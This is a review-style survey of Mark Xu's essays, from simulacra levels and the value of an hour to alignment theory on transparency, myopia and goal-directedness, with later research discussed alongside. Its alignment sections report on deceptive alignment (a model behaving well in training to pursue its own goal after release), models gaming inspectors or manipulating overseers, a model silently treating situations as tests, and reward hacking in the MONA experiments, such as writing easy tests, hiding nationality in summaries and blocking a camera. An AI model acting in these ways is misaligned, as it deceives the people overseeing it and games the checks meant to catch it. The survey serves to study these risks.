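*How Simulacra Levels Increase* describes how people can also choose what to say for their own benefit. Xu begins at level 0, where there is no language and people avoid the lion across the river. At level 1 they warn each other about it truthfully. Once enough people act on such warnings, lying becomes worthwhile, and at level 2 someone who wants to keep the food across the river says there is a lion there. When manipulation is common, people gain by joining others who are manipulating towards the same end, so at level 3 they repeat whatever a well-supplied group says about the lion. When most speech is about alliances, people start to exploit the alliances themselves, and at level 4 they switch to whichever group is gaining power and insist that they always agreed with it. Each level arises when the one before has become common enough to be worth exploiting,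 and several levels can exist at once. Xu supports this with a story rather than data, but the step from honesty to lying follows from Bayes' rule. If everyone reports real lions and half of all speakers also report a lion when there is none, a warning is only 2:1 evidence of a lion. Xu ends by warning that, because the lion is still real, playing at higher levels has drawbacks.

### What an hour is worth

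In *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think* (October 2021), Xu thinks that people whose pay will rise with experience should value an hour at more than they can earn in it now. People often use their current wage, so someone earning $50 an hour would pay at most $50 to save an hour.

Let w(t) be the hourly wage of someone with t hours of experience, and suppose a career would normally end at T hours. A person who saves an hour today and spends it working will finish with T + 1 hours. They still pass through every earlier stage, so the extra hour comes at the end of their career and is worth about w(T) rather than today's wage.

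Xu's example is a trader who earns $100 an hour and expects to earn $1,000 an hour after another 20,000 hours of work, or ten years. If money later were worth as much as money now, the trader should pay up to $1,000 to save an hour, even though an hour's work now earns only $100. Xu then allows for investment returns of 7% a year, which reduces the figure to about $500.

That correction is too large, because the trader doesn't have to wait ten years for the whole benefit. The saved hour earns $100 immediately, and the extra experience slightly raises the pay for every hour that follows. If the wage rises steadily, the total is worth about $750 today. If the same rise takes 40 years, the total is about $410, still four times the current wage.

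The argument is weaker where it assumes that people can turn a saved hour into paid work and experience. Several commenters objected that most can't. Employers set hourly workers' schedules, and an extra hour usually adds nothing to a salary. One commenter imagined a dishwasher whose pay will rise from $5 to $50 an hour over a career. Two free hours at the weekend aren't worth $100 to the dishwasher, or even $10, because the restaurant is closed and practising at home won't raise the wage.

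Another reader doubted that twice the practice produces twice the skill, since athletes don't train all day. If tiredness halves what the trader learns in the extra hour, the value of that hour drops from about $750 to $430. Xu says that people underestimate how much they lose by taking holidays, because holidays delay the growth of a career, but holidays that prevent tiredness may offset some of that loss.

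Xu advises people to consider borrowing money to save time, to be careful about long periods of exploration, and to fund promising young people so that they reach their best years sooner. In the last case, the "wage" is the good someone does. One reader replied that Xu's time was worth much more in 2021 than it would be ten years later, because people entering AI alignment in 2021 were shaping the whole field. The reader compared this to an hour of Larry Page's time when Google was new, which could have decided whether the company succeeded.

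Xu had already acknowledged that timing can matter more than experience. If the most important alignment research happens in the decade before AI transforms the world, which Xu supposed might be 2045 to 2055, saving a year in 2021 would make a researcher more experienced in that decade but wouldn't lengthen it. If AI transformed the world sooner, there would be less time to benefit from experience. The argument applies best to people like the trader, who can work extra hours when they choose, keep learning from them, and earn more as they improve. The post has attracted less interest than many of Xu's others, with 57 points and ten comments on Xu's list in May 2025.

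### A list of things an idiot wouldn't skip

Another user crossposted *If you weren't such an idiot* to LessWrong in March 2024, with Xu's agreement. It is a short list of things readers would supposedly do if they weren't idiots. They would carry batteries to recharge their phones and own spares of "any object that would make you sad if you didn't have it". They would also sleep six to nine hours a night, drink plenty of water, keep their rooms bright, use a password manager, and summarise what they read. Xu suggests a range of sports to try, and recommends looking up key numbers while thinking and checking that they are consistent.

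The post had 156 points and 74 comments in May 2025. Much of the criticism was about the tone. One reader downvoted it because they thought it encouraged self-talk that would harm most people on the site. Another said that patience had helped them a lot, while insulting themselves had made things worse. They had been slow to follow a personal finance blog, *Mr. Money Mustache*, because its author kept calling them an idiot. A third found the phrase fun and said it made noticing their own mistakes less painful.

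A more basic objection was that the problem is usually motivation. One commenter estimated that more than 90% of the people they know are aware that exercise, sleep and food matter but lack the drive to act. The successes readers reported fit this explanation, since most were purchases, which require motivation only once, while getting to bed on time requires it every night. One reader bought a second set of exercise equipment for their parents' house, so that visits wouldn't interrupt a run of workouts, and also bought an external battery and some multi-colour pens. That reader thought the results were "probably net-positive" but disagreed with the advice on water, sleep and summaries.

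Readers also argued about the spares. One owned a 30-year-old camera lens that they would hate to lose but couldn't afford to replace, and said that few people can buy a second car. Another would be miserable without a fridge but thought it absurd to own two, and said that most things that are easy to duplicate are also easy to replace quickly. A spare is worth buying when it costs less than the trouble it is likely to save. If someone loses half an hour five times a year to a forgotten laptop charger, and they value their time at $50 an hour, the loss is $125 a year, probably more than the price of another charger. A fridge seldom breaks down, and a second one would cost far more than a charger and take up a lot of space.

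Xu also called cycling without a helmet "absurdly dangerous". A commenter replied that cycling isn't very dangerous to begin with, although helmets cut injuries by a factor of about three. If both claims are right, a helmet is still a cheap precaution, but Xu's description is exaggerated. Calculations don't always help with such choices. One reader who recommended small cost-benefit analyses had used one to choose a gym, but forgot to count the journey back and picked the wrong gym, a mistake that cost less than €100.

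## Essays on alignment theory and theoretical research

The technical posts that Xu copied to the blog in early 2021 are mostly about what alignment researchers call deceptive alignment. Training rewards a neural network for its behaviour, and the network's goal, if it has one, stays unknown. A model with a goal of its own might behave well during training so that nobody changes that goal, then pursue it after release. Because tests of behaviour might miss this, Xu also considered defending against it by understanding what a model computes, or by building a model with no reason to plan ahead.

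### Three ways to understand a model

In *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021), Xu compares three kinds of transparency, which come from an earlier post by Hubinger:

- Inspection means examining a model after training, for example by studying the numerical weights that connect its artificial neurons.
- Transparency via training means rewarding the model for being easy to understand, as well as for doing its task.
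- Transparency via architecture means choosing a structure that is easier to understand from the start, such as a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions.

Xu asks how well each would work on larger models, how easily a model could game it, and how much understanding it would provide.

Inspecting a model took a lot of human labour in 2021. Researchers who studied the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, had to judge what each of the layer's 64 features did, and decided that 28 were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges. Xu thought that software might eventually do most of this work. Human judges can also make mistakes that a deceptive model might exploit. Xu expected the tools that scale best to be easier to game, because they are more likely to measure a stand-in for what people want to know. One precaution is to remove from the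 training data any information that would help a model fool its inspectors. In the extreme case, this means removing everything about human beings.

To train for transparency, researchers need a formula that scores how understandable a model is. Xu expected any such formula to be simple, and so to detect only simple properties. Training might also raise the score without making the model clearer, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. One project had trained neural networks to behave more like decision trees, but Xu says this did not make them more interpretable. A deceptive model could also game the score, and Xu expected this to put more pressure on the score than training itself would.

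Transparent architectures could not compete with ordinary neural networks in 2021, and some are less transparent than they look. The game-playing program MuZero has a part called a "value net", but nothing guarantees that it calculates only the value of a position. A decision tree may be readable with five variables but not with five million. Xu also mentions an electronic circuit designed by simulated evolution. The circuit relied on physical effects that nobody had foreseen, so it needed a logic gate that was not connected to the rest.

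Xu suggests combining the three. Designers could separate the part of a model that plans from the part that holds its values, then inspect the planner for preferences of its own or train it to have none. They could train a network to form clusters, so that different people could inspect different parts. They could also penalise each part of a model in proportion to how little they understand it. This last idea has the same weakness as inspection, since a part that fools the inspectors escapes the penalty. For a similar problem, Xu proposes that a more powerful overseer, built up in stages, do the inspecting during training.

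One commenter thought all this was "beating around the bush", because nobody knows what it means to understand a model well enough to rule out bad behaviour. The commenter wrote that researchers can recognise a filter but probably couldn't tell whether a group of filters together carried out a search. Xu agreed that the post made "~0 progress" on that problem, but said it offered a potentially useful framing and something for people to link to.

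### How far inspection has come

Researchers can now automate some of the work of inspecting a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and not truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

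*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from seeking a full account of how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence, but the need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

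Inspection has therefore become useful for finding particular problems, as Xu hoped, but it still cannot rule out every kind of bad behaviour, which was the commenter's complaint.

### Why an agent that ignores the future might be safer

A deceptive model gives up something now, by behaving as people want, in order to gain later. *Open Problems in Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) considers myopic agents, which give later rewards no weight and so seem to have no reason to make this trade. For example, a myopic agent trained to imitate a person would not give the person a simple plan today to make them easier to imitate while they carry it out tomorrow, as a non-myopic agent might.

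A myopic agent can still make honest mistakes. Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent that sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips. They also distinguish myopic training, which rewards an agent only for the present, from myopic cognition, in which the agent actually considers only the present. Myopic training might not produce myopic cognition, and they admit they don't know exactly what myopic cognition is.

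Their main example is a button. An agent that presses it gets a reward of 1 in the current episode, but the agent in the next episode loses 10. Refraining resembles deception because it gives up reward now for more reward later, so Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses. The agent's reward in the current episode also depends on what its predecessor did:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
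|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | +1 |
| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

If the agent treats its predecessor's choice as fixed, it presses, because pressing earns it 1 more whichever choice the predecessor made. But if it knows that its predecessor reasoned in the same way and must have made the same choice, it gets −9 by pressing and 0 by refraining, so it refrains. It then behaves like an agent protecting the next episode, even though it cares only about its own. Refraining has the higher expected reward whenever the agent thinks there is more than a 55% chance that its predecessor's choice matched its own.

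Choosing on the assumption that similar agents will make the same choice is called superrationality. (Both copies of the post say here that such an agent might "press the button", the opposite of what the argument implies. The mistake probably dates from an earlier version of the example, which left other errors that readers caught.)

Superrationality is one of four open problems in the post. The others are:

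- An agent may not know where it is in time. If pressing costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000, an agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being past that step will refrain. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment may behave deceptively in case the benefit is available now.
- An agent may suspect that its existence depended on its behaviour. Suppose it can pay 1 to give its predecessor 10, and the predecessor decided whether to let it exist by predicting whether it would pay. It may then pay, even though it already exists. A deployed model might serve the values of earlier versions for the same reason.
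- An agent can pursue a bad goal myopically, such as "do not press the button" or "do well in training". Xu and Hubinger thought that training was unlikely to produce the second goal, because it is more complicated than most of the objectives that people train for.

### Two proposed remedies

Xu and Hubinger think that most of these problems arise because the agent is "too smart". They propose looking for a "dumb decision theory", a rule for making choices that would make an agent always defect against copies of itself, cheat on deals with agents at other times, never doubt who or when it is, and never pay to have been created. The agent must also never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends pressing the button and meets most of these conditions, but it fails the last one because an agent that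 follows it could often do better by rewriting itself to follow another theory.

The other proposal is to protect the person who approves the agent's actions, because even a myopic agent can manipulate that person to gain immediate approval. Ideally the person would judge each action from a state of mind that the action can't affect, but they need information about the action, and any information affects them. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example from Richard Ngo, in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it, while one who doesn't will find it harder to predict the novel's effects.

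Comments on the forum version, *Open Problems with Myopia*, led to several changes. The post had opened by suggesting that an agent seeking human approval would be safe in theory, because people approve only safe actions. After one reader called such an agent obviously unsafe and another doubted the reasoning, Xu and Hubinger replaced that example with the imitator.

Another reader felt "a sense of doom" about controlling very capable AI by keeping it dumb in certain ways, and thought getting an agent to follow the dumb theory would be about as hard as aligning it. The reader added that making the agent sure of its identity wouldn't be enough, since it might be sure it was in a simulation. The reply was that the agent would have a different design and be "dumb" only by human standards. According to another comment, ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards reward-seeking agents for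 defecting in dilemmas like these, if they encounter them in training, but may do little about the simulation problem.

Someone also asked how to train for myopia when nobody can see how a model reasons. The answer was that rewarding myopic behaviour would probably not be enough and training would have to involve examining the model's mechanisms, which requires the transparency that Xu's other post discusses.

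### Myopic training in practice

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a form of myopic training called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the sum of present and later rewards, so it can learn to act now to make a later reward easier to get. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they are a good idea.

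The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards and approval on each.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests, and its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

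In the second, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approve or reject it from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

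In the third task, a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the game. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for twice the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

MONA depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back. The method also doesn't prevent bad actions that earn a high reward in a single step, including manipulating the overseer. Xu and Hubinger wanted to prevent such manipulation by protecting the overseer's judgement. MONA may also keep agents from finding good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but thought that much more capable ones might need it.

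The paper doesn't cite Xu and Hubinger's post and answers a narrower question. It shows that myopic training can remove an incentive to plan reward hacks, but not that the trained model thinks myopically. None of its experiments involve an agent that reasons about its predecessors or wonders whether it is in training.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid game. In Google DeepMind's published data for a neural-network version, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent, which had a perfect overseer, never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced that overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and thinks they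 had not learned enough. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage a more complicated cheat, so it remains unclear whether a learned overseer would stop a competent agent from cheating.

### Goals inside the machine

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), Xu observes that most discussion calls a system goal-directed if assuming a goal helps to predict its behaviour. He proposes looking inside the system instead, for a compact representation of a goal and a separate process that pursues it. The two tests can give different results, since a program might solve mazes by rules of thumb or by systematic search. Xu conjectures that the results will usually match when goals are complicated and environments varied enough. In a comment on the forum version, a co-writer of the literature review Xu relied on broadly agreed with the conjectures,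 but pointed out that some earlier work had already looked at mechanisms and that the two maze-solvers might behave alike only in the mazes used to train and test them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by comparing a language model's moves on a grid with the best possible moves and examining its internal representations.

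### Xu's method for theoretical research

Xu wrote *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022) at ARC, mostly from conversations with Christiano. Many people, Xu thinks, imagine a theorist sitting in a room until a brilliant idea arrives. Xu describes something closer to experimental science, in which the theorist studies examples, forms a hypothesis and tries to prove it wrong. The examples are thought experiments and small calculations instead of measurements. For someone designing an algorithm, the work has four parts:

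1. Decide what the algorithm should do in realistic cases, by working through a few of them by hand.
2. Turn these into cases simple enough to write out in full, and decide what should happen in each.
3. Find a general algorithm that gives the right answer in all the simple cases without treating any of them specially.
4. Look for a case in which the algorithm gives the wrong answer, then use it to revise the earlier steps.

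Xu usually spends a day or two on one part before moving to another, and would start to worry after about three days. He also suggests trying a few quick solutions before the second step, in case the problem is easy. Most of the proposals in ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows) were quick attempts like this. None worked, but they showed where the difficulties were.

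Xu's example comes from the same project. Two cameras, x and y, watch a diamond. Each shows a diamond if the diamond (d) is there or if someone has hacked that camera (hx or hy):

x = d OR hx

y = d OR hy

The researcher wants a rule that uses the AI's knowledge of these facts to determine whether the diamond is there. The rule d is correct, but "x AND y" is wrong because a thief could hack both cameras and take the diamond. Xu leaves open whether "d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy" would be acceptable. That rule never returns yes when the diamond is gone, but it returns no when the diamond is safe and someone has hacked a camera.

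If a single hack, h, affects both cameras, then x and y both equal "d OR h". Swapping d and h leaves both equations unchanged, so the equations alone don't show which is the diamond and which is the hack. Xu then asks what the simple model leaves out.

Xu says that examples of the third and fourth steps would need too much background, but this one can be extended. Suppose the proposed algorithm is to report whichever fact affects both cameras. It correctly picks d when the cameras have separate hacks, but fails when they share one, because d and h then both qualify. The researcher then has to return to realistic cases and look for some other difference between diamonds and hacks.

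Most of Xu's other advice is about being specific. For example, Xu says that trying a sorting method on the list 4, 2, 1, 3 will probably show whether it meets the goal of using fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons for n items. That list is too short to show this, because the limit for four items is 16 comparisons and even a method that compares every pair needs only six. Such a method first exceeds the limit at 18 items, where it needs 153 comparisons and the limit is about 150. Xu is still right that an exact target makes failures easier to find than a vague one such as "fast enough".

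Xu also advises researchers to ask what they hope to learn before starting a calculation, to explore several directions before going far in one, and to expect concrete progress every few days or weeks. In the longest comment, a reader objected that Charles Darwin would have failed this test. The commenter wrote that Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* largely for fun, and later took more than a year to get from the idea that breeders select animals to the idea that nature does. The commenter also mentioned Michael Faraday, who did many of his experiments because they seemed interesting.

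Xu had said at the start that the post describes one way of doing one kind of research, and designing an algorithm for a known task is different from wondering why species vary. But the objection matters for alignment, where researchers often disagree about what the task is. Another reader asked whether days or weeks was the right timescale for other fields, such as computational complexity. Xu replied only to a reader who had found a mistake in the camera example.

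The post appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It was probably never on Xu's blog, since the LessWrong version doesn't link to the blog, though Xu might have copied the post there later.

### Votes and links

The short essays generally drew more discussion. In May 2025 the post on research had 91 points and six comments on Xu's list, well behind both "If you weren't such an idiot..." and "Strong Evidence is Common". This is partly because more people can comment on everyday subjects such as phone chargers. However, "Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think", which is also on a general subject, scored lower than the research post.

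The myopia post does better when measured by links. More than 30 later posts and comments link to it, including three posts that scored over 160 points, and people were still linking to it in March 2026. Some of the links are Xu's own, including one from "Agents Over Cartesian World Models". By contrast, a reviewer of "Strong Evidence is Common" had seen only one reference to that essay. "Transparency Trichotomy" has only five such links, but one is from a widely read plan for interpretability research.
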